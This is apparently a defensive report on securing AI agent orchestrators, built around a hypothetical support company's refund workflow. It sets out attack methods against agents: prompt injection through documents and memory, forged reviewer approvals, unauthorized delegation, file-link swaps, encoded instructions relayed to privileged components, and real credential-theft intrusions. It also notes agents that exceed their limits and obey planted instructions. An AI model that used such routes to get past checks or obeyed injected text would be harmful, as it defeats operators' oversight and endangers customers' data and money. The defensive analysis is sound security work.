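Suppose the support company's refund workflow looks up orders through an MCP server that can only read them. The server's entry in the tool list looks like this:

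```json
"orders": {
  "command": "order-server",
  "args": ["--access", "read"]
}
```

Someone then changes one word:

```json
"orders": {
  "command": "order-server",
  "args": ["--access", "write"]
}
```

An approval stored under the name `orders` would cover both versions of the entry. Checking the command as well would still miss the change, because both versions use the same command. Codex administrators can set a list of permitted MCP servers, but the list matches local servers by name and command, so it might allow this edit. If the approval were tied to a hash of the whole entry, the edit would change the hash and the user would have to approve the new version.

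Mindgard proposes hashing every settings file that can start a program, along with any scripts those files refer to. If a hash no longer matched at the start of a session, the agent would show what had changed and who had changed it, and would not use the new settings until the user approved them. Hashing whole files removes the need to list the dangerous settings. Datadog Security Labs argues that a list of dangerous environment variables can never be complete, because any program can treat a variable as an instruction to run something.

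Codex requires a review of hooks, but OpenAI's *Hooks* describes two exceptions. Hooks from an administrator need no review, and people who run Codex in automated jobs can turn off the check with a command-line option. OpenAI intends this option for cases where they have already vetted the hooks some other way.

VS Code, which Mindgard cited as a precedent, appears to have moved in the opposite direction. As of December 2026, once a user has trusted a project, servers in its settings can start without a separate prompt. VS Code advises users to check those settings themselves, including changes made by others.

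As with scripts named in a hook, a hash of the entry alone would not reveal that someone had replaced the `order-server` program. It also would not reveal a remote server's new tool descriptions unless the orchestrator hashes those too. The agent must also be unable to change the stored hashes, or it could record an approval for its own change.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

Protected files and hashes often lead to an approval prompt, but people seem to catch few dangerous requests that way. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it, while the classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

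Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain all the missed commands, since testers missed about five in six even when they had seen few prompts.

Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, and the testers had no projects at stake. People might read more carefully when their own database is at risk. But in real use, they approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier Anthropic article. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless actions. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. They may just want a different plan, but they do seem to read the plans.

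Mindgard expects prompts about changed settings to be rare and therefore noticeable. The experiment only partly supports this. Rarer prompts would probably help, but the rejection rate was low early on too. A prompt that shows the old and new text side by side might work better, though nobody appears to have tested that.

People who tire of prompts also create rules to avoid them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allow any code in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing every command. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on.

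Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier with artificial attacks that were not specifically about settings. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Teams that don't want a model to approve writes to protected files can start Claude Code in a restricted mode, where the classifier cannot do so.

### Separate rights to edit, publish and run

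On a shared platform, the server can refuse changes from anyone without the right role, so no one has to judge a prompt. The most useful division is to have separate permissions for editing a draft, publishing it as the live version, and running the live version.

This division reduces effective authority. The employee who could otherwise reach the orders database by editing the live order-tracking workflow could not use the database password until someone else published the draft.

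Test runs can bypass controls on publishing. Authors need to test their drafts, and if a test uses the live credentials, the author can reach the database without publishing anything. Drafts therefore need separate credentials that work only on test data.

Google Cloud divides access to Dialogflow agents into fairly narrow roles. One role only lets people converse with an agent, and another only lets them read its settings. Other roles let them edit a particular flow, which is one part of a conversation, or a particular environment, which determines the saved versions that customers reach. Giving the flow and environment roles to different people roughly separates editing from publishing. Another role covers webhooks, which connect the agent to outside services.

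Administrators can also add a condition that limits a role to one agent. Google then applies the role only when the full name of the requested resource begins with that agent's project, region and identifier. For example, a temporary employee could edit the agent that answers questions about opening hours, but not the one that handles payments. A role can also have an expiry date, which suits someone with a known leaving date.

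Such a condition limits only the role it belongs to. Google combines all the roles a person holds, so an employee who also has the general Editor role for the project can still change every agent in it. The condition also can't stop code from escaping from one agent into a shared runtime, as happened in the Rogue Agent case.

Authors and runtimes should also have separate accounts. A runtime needs credentials for outside systems, but it usually only needs to read its own configuration. If the order-tracking workflow's account could not write to the address-change workflow's settings folder, the same employee would no longer have effective authority over the customer records. Separate accounts also make the logs easier to interpret, because workflow edits made from a runtime account are rarely legitimate.

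### Review before deployment and alerts afterwards

The platform can check who publishes a change but not whether the change makes sense, so the company can have a second person review each one. To do this, it keeps its workflows, prompts and tool lists in version control, as text files with a history of who changed what. Once a change is approved, a deployment program copies the new version to the orchestrator. If only that program's account can publish, nobody can skip the review by using the editing screen.

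Reviewers have to recognize which lines matter. Mindgard notes that GitHub tells maintainers to be especially alert to changes in the folder that defines automated jobs. A company can similarly require a named reviewer for its settings files, so that a change from `read` to `write` is not overlooked in a long list of code changes.

When a second person must review a change, coding agents make it less clear who qualifies. If an agent writes a change under a programmer's login and that programmer approves it, only one person has looked at it. The reviewer should be someone other than the person who started the agent.

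Anyone with direct access to the orchestrator's server or database can still alter the running configuration. A separate program can detect such changes afterwards by regularly exporting the running configuration, comparing it with the approved copy and sending a drift alert if they differ. It has to check the configuration the orchestrator uses, which in LiteLLM can include models in the database as well as those in the file. It should compare model addresses but leave out the keys, to avoid creating another copy of them. OpenAI similarly recommends change control for Codex's managed settings and periodic comparisons with users' local files.

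With an hourly check, a hostile change could stay in effect for up to an hour, which may be long enough to copy a database. The program could restore the approved copy automatically, but that might destroy evidence or undo an urgent repair. The program should also run under an account the orchestrator cannot use, or an intruder might turn it off.

### One change to the support deployment

Suppose the support company wants its refund workflow to mark orders as refunded, so the `orders` server needs write access. The company keeps its workflows and tool list in a version-controlled project.

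1. A programmer asks Claude Code to change `read` to `write`. The tool list is a protected file, so in Manual mode Claude Code asks first. The programmer approves this one edit.
2. The programmer starts a test. The entry's hash has changed, so an orchestrator that checks hashes asks for approval of the new version. The test runs on a copy of the orders database.
3. The programmer submits the draft for review but has no right to publish it.
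4. A colleague sees the changed word, asks why the workflow needs write access, and approves the change after hearing the reason.
5. The deployment account publishes the approved version.
6. The next drift check compares the two copies and finds no difference.

How far an attacker would get depends on the access they start with. Hidden text in a customer's email might lead the agent to propose the same edit, and a tired programmer might approve it, but the colleague would then see a change nobody had requested. Someone with an editor's stolen password would get no further than a draft. Someone who could run commands on the orchestrator's server could change the live entry directly, and only the drift alert would reveal it. A programmer and a reviewer working together could get a harmful change through every stage.

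### The costs of these controls

Changing a word in a visual builder takes a minute, but with a required review it might take a day if the reviewer is busy. There seem to be no published measurements of this delay for agent configuration, or of how many harmful changes reviewers catch. A company could review only changes that give a workflow more power, such as new tools, credentials, code, model addresses or approval limits, and let the support team correct wording without review. Rewording a prompt can also redirect an agent, so this exemption is safest for workflows with few permissions.

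Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Approval prompts also take time. Anthropic reports that, among business customers that adopted auto mode, people using it completed about 25% more code changes, although people who choose auto mode may already have been more productive. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because fatigue with prompts was pushing engineers towards skipping the checks entirely.

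In an emergency, waiting for a reviewer can do more harm than a careless change. If a refund workflow starts paying customers twice at 2 a.m., the person on duty must stop it immediately. The company can let that person switch off any workflow without a review, because this gives nobody new permissions. For repairs that require an edit, it can keep an emergency role that expires soon after use. Using the role alerts other staff and triggers a review the next day. Anthropic made a similar choice for one managed setting, the minimum version of Claude Code that may run. Claude Code ignores an invalid value for this setting, so a faulty policy cannot lock everyone out.

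Visual builders are meant for people who don't use version control, and few support teams would want to learn it just to change a sentence in a refund reply. The company can instead let staff save drafts as usual and click a button to send each one to a reviewer, then have a program store the approved version in version control. The reviewer needs a readable comparison of the draft with the current version, because exported workflows often contain screen positions and other details that make it hard to find the change that matters. If the builder cannot keep drafts separate from live workflows, the company can run two installations and let staff edit only the one with test credentials.

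## Controls that limit the damage from a compromised orchestrator

Reviews and protected files do little to stop an attacker who can already run commands on the orchestrator's server. At the support company, the attacker could read anything in the workflow builder's memory, send any request the builder can send, and falsify who asked for it. They could also bypass the €50 approval rule, because they would control the builder that enforces it.

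A limit still holds after the orchestrator is compromised if something outside the orchestrator enforces it, such as the operating system, a firewall, a database or the payment company. No single limit of this kind prevents all the damage, so companies need several.

### Separate processes for formulas and secrets

In Cohen and Fogel's attacks on n8n, a formula that escaped its sandbox could reach every stored credential because it ran in the same process that held the key to decrypt them. Cohen and Fogel recommend evaluating formulas in one process and handling credentials in another, with a narrow, authenticated connection between the two.

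In the refund workflow, one process would evaluate the formula that looks up the customer's name, without holding any keys. Another would hold the payment company's key and accept only one kind of message, containing an order number and an amount. The operating system stops each process from reading the other's memory, so an attacker who escaped from the formula would find no key. This protection doesn't require a complete list of dangerous JavaScript.

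The attacker could still send messages to the second process and have it issue refunds without seeing the key. That process would be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The harm depends on which messages the process accepts. If a message could also name the web address to contact, the attacker could have the key sent to their own server. If the process accepts only refund requests for existing orders, the attacker can do much less.

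Cohen and Fogel recommend this design but did not test it. The closest real example they cite is Zapier, a workflow service that runs customers' code blocks in isolated environments on AWS Lambda. Researchers found a flaw, ZAPESCAPE, that arose because all users of an account shared one environment. The flaw did not break the isolation between environments, and Zapier dealt with it by giving each user a separate one. The support company could make a similar mistake by letting all 12 workflows share one secrets process.

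n8n's newer formula engine goes part of the way. It isolates formulas without necessarily moving the secrets to another process, because a V8 isolate can run inside the main program's process.

### Credentials that expire

The process that calls outside systems still needs credentials, but it can request each one from an outside service when a workflow needs it instead of storing them. The service verifies the process's identity, checks which credentials it may have, issues one that works for one system and a few operations, and records the request. The credential expires after a set time, such as an hour.

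*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which Australia's cyber security centre wrote with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since given similar advice, according to Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The NCSC also tells companies to count SSH keys and logged-in sessions, as well as API keys, when they estimate how much damage an agent could do.

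A rough way to compare arrangements is to multiply the number of credentials an attacker could copy by the number of days each stays valid. For the support deployment, this gives:

| Arrangement | Credentials in the process | Valid for | Exposure in credential-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process, long-lived credentials | 20 | 90 days | 1,800 |
| Split process, long-lived credentials | 2 | 90 days | 180 |
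| One process, short-lived credentials | 20 | 1 hour | 0.83 |
| Split process, short-lived credentials | 2 | 1 hour | 0.08 |

Splitting the process reduces the exposure by a factor of 10, and the shorter lifetime reduces it by a factor of 2,160. The figures assume that the attacker copies the credentials just after the service issues them and that nobody revokes them. They also count a parcel-tracking credential the same as a payment credential, so a company should consider what each credential can do as well as the total.

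The calculation covers a single theft. An attacker who keeps control of the process can request new credentials every hour, just as the workflow does. Over 10 days, they would get about 20 credential-days of access from the split process instead of 0.08. If the service would issue any of the 20 credentials to that process on request, they would get about 200. Short lifetimes therefore limit the damage from theft more than the damage from live misuse, which depends mainly on which credentials the service will issue to the process and how soon someone notices the intruder.

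An hour is also a long time for an automated attack. On one Langflow decoy, the attacker's program collected credentials and sent them out in about 20 seconds. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) warns that attackers now use AI agents to carry out intrusions faster and against more organizations.

Expiry helps most with keys that people have forgotten. The LiteLLM master key that leaked in May 2026 still worked about five months later, when an attacker used it. Even with a 90-day lifetime, it would have expired by then.

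An outside service also makes an intrusion easier to stop and investigate. The company can tell the service to stop issuing credentials to the builder, and those the builder already holds will expire within the hour. With stored keys, staff would have to revoke 20 of them in 20 systems. The service's log shows which credentials it issued, so investigators don't have to assume the attacker took everything. The log is reliable only if the orchestrator cannot alter it, and ASD's ACSC similarly advises isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs.

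The service has to recognize the process somehow, and an attacker who controls the process can use its identity. ASD's ACSC suggests that agents prove cryptographically that they are running expected, unmodified code. Such a check might have detected the altered startup file in RAGFlow, but probably not the hostile workflow in Kestra, which Kestra's own code ran as designed.

The service is another component that can fail, and if it did, all 12 workflows would soon stop. Some outside systems may accept only long-lived keys, which would have to stay in the secrets process. Goel (2026) adds in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* that narrow tokens need extra infrastructure and can complicate workflows.

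#### Secrets in environment variables

The attackers in the LiteLLM intrusion took the gateway's keys from its environment variables. Microsoft (2026) recommends keeping provider keys in a managed secret store instead. An attacker on the gateway could still request keys from the store, but the store would log the requests and could refuse some of them.

Goel, who works at Microsoft, tested a related measure with an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had five tools. The experiment ran each of four scenarios 10 times without defenses and 10 times with them. Without defenses, the agent behaved unsafely in every run of two scenarios, one with secrets in environment variables and one in which a pipeline script sent secrets out. In the other two, also without defenses, it followed instructions planted in project files in nine of 10 runs, and in four of 10 it used a shell when reading and writing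 files would have been enough.

Goel reports that simple defenses, such as removing secrets from the environment, substantially reduced unsafe behavior. The experiment used a single agent and 10 runs per scenario, which is enough to show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Goel also assumed that attackers could influence the agent only through what it read, so the experiment did not test the defenses against an attacker who controls the server.

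### Spending caps on gateway keys

Microsoft recommends giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit, instead of letting teams share the gateway's master key. If the support team's key has a limit of €20 a day, a thief could spend at most that much each day until someone revokes the key, and revoking it would not interrupt other teams. If the key reaches its limit at 9 a.m. on a quiet day, staff also know which key to investigate.

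A spending cap limits the bill but not what the attacker does with the requests. A few cents' worth of requests may be enough to process a stolen customer list. An attacker could also use up the budget on purpose, which would stop the refund workflow for the rest of the day.

If attackers control the gateway itself, they can ignore its caps and use the providers' keys directly. Only caps that the providers enforce would still apply, so the company should set those too, where providers offer them.

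### Limits on outgoing connections

An attacker has to send stolen data out of the server, and many attacks also download programs from outside. Microsoft recommends blocking all outgoing connections by default and allowing only those to the model providers and services the software needs. It also advises blocking connections to bare IP addresses and unusual ports, and sending permitted traffic through a firewall or proxy that checks domain names.

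These rules would have hindered the LiteLLM intrusion, in which some of the attackers' programs contacted bare IP addresses on an unusual port. The attackers also tried other ways of sending the data, but a firewall that blocked the destination would have stopped those too. A rule that restricted only ports would have been weaker, since malicious software can use a common port. The mining software in the Kestra intrusion, for example, used port 443, the normal port for secure web traffic.

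A list of permitted addresses would also have exposed the redirected model requests that Cohen and Fogel demonstrated in n8n, because the workflows would have failed and someone would have looked for the reason. The list has to be on a firewall or proxy that the orchestrator cannot reconfigure, or the attacker could add an address.

An attacker can still send data out through permitted destinations. The support company's builder has to email customers at any address, so an attacker could email data to themselves. If the list allows a model provider, an attacker might send data to their own account with the same provider, because a list of domain names doesn't distinguish between accounts. The NCSC suggests service-aware proxies, and such a proxy might be able to check which account a request uses.

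Data can also leave without the orchestrator opening a connection. The attackers in the Kestra intrusion saved the data they collected in Kestra's own key-value store, where someone with access to Kestra's exposed interface could presumably read it. Attackers can also hide small amounts of data in the names sent in domain name lookups, so Microsoft recommends filtering and logging those lookups as well.

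### Restricted database accounts

Microsoft recommends giving the gateway a dedicated database account that can use only the tables it needs, and making the database unreachable from the public internet. These measures protect everything else in the database, but they might not have protected the two tables that the attackers copied from LiteLLM, because those tables hold the model settings and virtual keys that the gateway must read to work. Moving the provider keys out of the database would have made the copied tables less valuable.

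A narrower account can limit how much data a program reads as well as which tables. The order-tracking workflow needs only one order at a time, so the company could give the workflow's account no access to the orders table and let it call only a database function that returns one order for a matching order number and email address. An attacker could then look up orders from customers whose messages pass through the builder, but could not copy the whole table with one query. Staff who want a monthly report would need a different account.

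### No access to the container control socket

The Kestra attackers read the secrets of neighboring containers through Docker's control socket. Without access to the socket, they would have had to find another way out of Kestra's container, although they could still have mined cryptocurrency inside it and used Kestra's own credentials.

Microsoft describes this access in its account of the intrusion and advises watching for unexpected use of the socket, but does not list removing the access as a preventive measure. Removing it is simple if nobody needs it. For orchestrators that start a new container for each task, the company could put a small service between the orchestrator and the socket to start only approved containers with fixed settings. The orchestrator could then request a task but could not inspect other containers or give a new one access to the machine's files.

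Build and deployment systems can leave a similar gap. Goel describes a sandboxed agent that can trigger a deployment pipeline, which runs outside the sandbox with production credentials. Although the sandbox works as intended, the agent can change the live system by choosing what the pipeline runs. The agent's effective authority therefore includes the pipeline's permissions.

### Twelve attacks on four frameworks

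An orchestrator needs access to some systems to do its job, so protecting those systems depends on checking each request. Lazer and colleagues' November 2026 study of LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw provides evidence of where those checks belong.

The attacker in the study could give the agent instructions, tamper with documents, files and memory, and pose as another agent, but had no stolen credentials and no control over the machine. The researchers counted an attack on tools or files as successful only if the forbidden effect occurred, such as the agent opening a protected file.

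| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Hostile instruction in the user's request | Three of four wordings failed everywhere; the fourth made agents on three frameworks open a secret file, but none revealed its contents |
| Hostile instruction in a document | Same result |
| Combining permitted tools to read a secret file | Succeeded on all four |
| Changing a file link after its check | Succeeded on all four |
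| File path that leads outside the permitted folder | Failed on all four |
| Injected shell commands | Failed on all four; LangChain's agent complied, but an approval step stopped the commands |
| Encoded instruction passed to a more privileged component | Succeeded on three, partly on LangChain |
| Hostile command passed from a planning agent to an executing one | A filter blocked it on all four |
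| False claims in the conversation | Agents repeated them in 67% to 93% of answers |
| False records in long-term memory | Agents repeated them in 45% to 49% of answers |
| Unauthorized delegation to another agent | Succeeded on all four without an authorization check; failed on all four with one |
| Forged approval from a reviewer | Succeeded on all four without verification; failed on all four with it |

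In the test that combined tools, the agent had to summarize a report, but it also had tools for reading, encoding and writing files. Each tool was legitimate, and nothing checked whether the task required it. A company could prevent this by giving the agent only the summarizing tool for that task.

The file link attack exploited the delay between checking a link and opening it. The software checked the link while it pointed to a permitted file. The attacker then pointed the link at a private file, which the software opened, relying on the earlier check. The attack with a hostile file path failed because three frameworks worked out where the path really led, while OpenClaw relied on its sandbox.

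Splitting an orchestrator into processes may do little to limit damage if one process acts on whatever another sends it. In the case of the encoded instruction, the component that decoded the text could not touch any files, but its output went automatically to another component that could create them and acted on whatever it received. Restricting the first component therefore achieved little.

The delegation attack had a similar structure. A planted request claimed an administrator's authority and told one agent to have a more privileged agent read a protected file. Without a check, the second agent read the file and put the secret in its report. In the protected version, the software checked whether the requesting agent was allowed to delegate that action and removed the request if not. Text that merely claimed a reviewer's approval was also enough until the software required a structured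 approval record for the exact action and file.

The study's agents ran on gpt-4o-mini, an old model, so the results are better evidence of where checks belong than of how well current models resist attacks. The file link attack depended least on the model, since the agent requested a file it was allowed to read. In the delegation and approval tests, the same model was safe only when the check was in place.

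The memory results are harder to interpret because they may partly reflect a weak setup. In the long-term memory test, the agents answered only 24% to 33% of ordinary questions correctly by the study's own measure. The protected versions also included checks written for the application, so their results don't show that any of the four frameworks is safe as delivered.

### Why the receiving system has to check

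In their protected versions, Lazer and colleagues built the checks into the agent application. An attacker who controls the orchestrator can remove such a check, skip it or forge the record it looks for. The study did not test this, because its attacker never controlled the machine. A check meant to withstand such an attacker has to be in the system that receives the request and rely on something the orchestrator cannot forge.

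The payment company in the support deployment checks only the key, and probably won't adopt the support company's rules. The support company can instead give the key to a small refund service of its own and have the orchestrator send its requests there. This is the separate secrets process from the refund example, with rules added. The service could look up each order itself, refund no more than the customer paid, refund each order only once, and send the money only to the card that paid for it.

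An attacker who controls the orchestrator could then give undeserved refunds to real customers but could not pay themselves, unless they had also placed an order. Each false refund under €50 would still look valid, so the service also needs a daily limit. If the company normally refunds about €800 a day, a limit of €1,500 would leave room for busy days and cap the daily loss.

For refunds over €50, the refund service could require an approval that the orchestrator cannot produce. A separate approval page would show a member of staff the order and the amount, then sign both once they approve. The refund service would check the signature and accept it only once. The orchestrator must not display the page, or an attacker who controls it could show one amount and submit another for signing.

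If a request comes from an employee, the receiving system can check the employee's own permissions, as Google does when Dialogflow reads stored files. Goel recommends on-behalf-of tokens, which let an agent act for a user without exceeding that user's rights. A compromised orchestrator could still misuse each token it receives until the token expires, and an administrator's token would allow more damage than an ordinary employee's.

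The receiving system should also check permissions on every request. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical customer support agent that checks permissions once at startup and then relies on the stored result. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, uses the old "allow" decisions to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance recommends a central service that authorizes each request as it arrives. Checking every request also lets the company revoke a permission immediately, but the central service becomes a target itself.

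None of these checks protects information that the orchestrator must process. While attackers control the builder, they can read every customer message it handles. The company can reduce this loss only by sending less data through the builder, for example by leaving out home addresses when a refund doesn't require them.

### Microsoft's advice and the agencies' guidance

Microsoft's recommendations come from intrusions it investigated, and they mostly concern the server's accounts, keys, database and network connections. The national agencies deal more with the agent's identity and permissions, and with human oversight.

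ASD's ACSC gives the most cautious guidance. In May 2026, it advised organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would exclude the refund workflow, which moves money and handles customer records. Microsoft advises no such restriction and assumes that companies will keep running these systems.

The NCSC published its advice on August 20 after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved. Mascellino reports that the agency warned against relying solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. It recommends sandboxes for riskier uses and advises running agents separately from the models and supporting systems where possible. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace this provisional advice.

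The US standards institute NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), which gives voluntary advice mainly to organizations that train or test highly capable AI, or "super intelligence" as the document calls it. The advice may also apply to companies that deploy such systems. It covers agents that exceed their limits without instructions from anyone, and excludes incidents caused by prompt injection. The technical advice still overlaps with Microsoft's, because an agent acting on its own and an attacker who controls the agent can use the same permissions. Both documents recommend minimal access, a strict list of permitted connections and a monitored route for network traffic.

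NIST, NSA and CISA also tell organizations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. A limit that depends on a gap going unnoticed is therefore weak against a capable agent, even without an outside attacker.

The evidence for the individual measures varies:

| Measure | Who recommends it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas and secrets in separate processes | Cohen and Fogel; the agencies recommend isolation more generally | Expert judgement, with partial support from Zapier's experience |
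| Narrow, short-lived credentials | ASD's ACSC and the NCSC | Expert judgement; the exposure calculation is arithmetic, not a test |
| Secrets kept out of environment variables | Microsoft and Goel | One small experiment with an agent |
| Team keys with spending caps | Microsoft | Expert judgement |
| Outgoing connections blocked by default | Microsoft, the NCSC, and NIST, NSA and CISA | Expert judgement, informed by real intrusions |
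| Restricted database accounts | Microsoft | Expert judgement, informed by one intrusion |
| No access to the container control socket | Follows from the agencies' general advice on minimal access | One intrusion shows the harm; no test of the remedy |
| Authorization checked on each request | ASD's ACSC, and Lazer and colleagues | Tested on four frameworks, but not with a compromised orchestrator |

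Microsoft's investigations show what attackers reached when these limits were missing or inadequate, but they do not measure how much damage each limit would have prevented. The expert judgement behind the limits is based on experience with other software. Companies used separate processes, firewalls and restricted accounts long before AI agents existed, and those mechanisms work the same way whatever software they confine. The uncertainty is whether a particular company has set them up correctly around its orchestrator.

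A company can test that itself, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend attacking the controls before relying on them. The support company could build a copy of its deployment with invented customers and test credentials, then let a tester run commands as the workflow builder. The tester would try to reach each of the 20 connected systems, the other containers and an address outside the permitted list, and to issue a refund above the limit. Any successful attempt points to a permission that the company needs to remove or knowingly accept.
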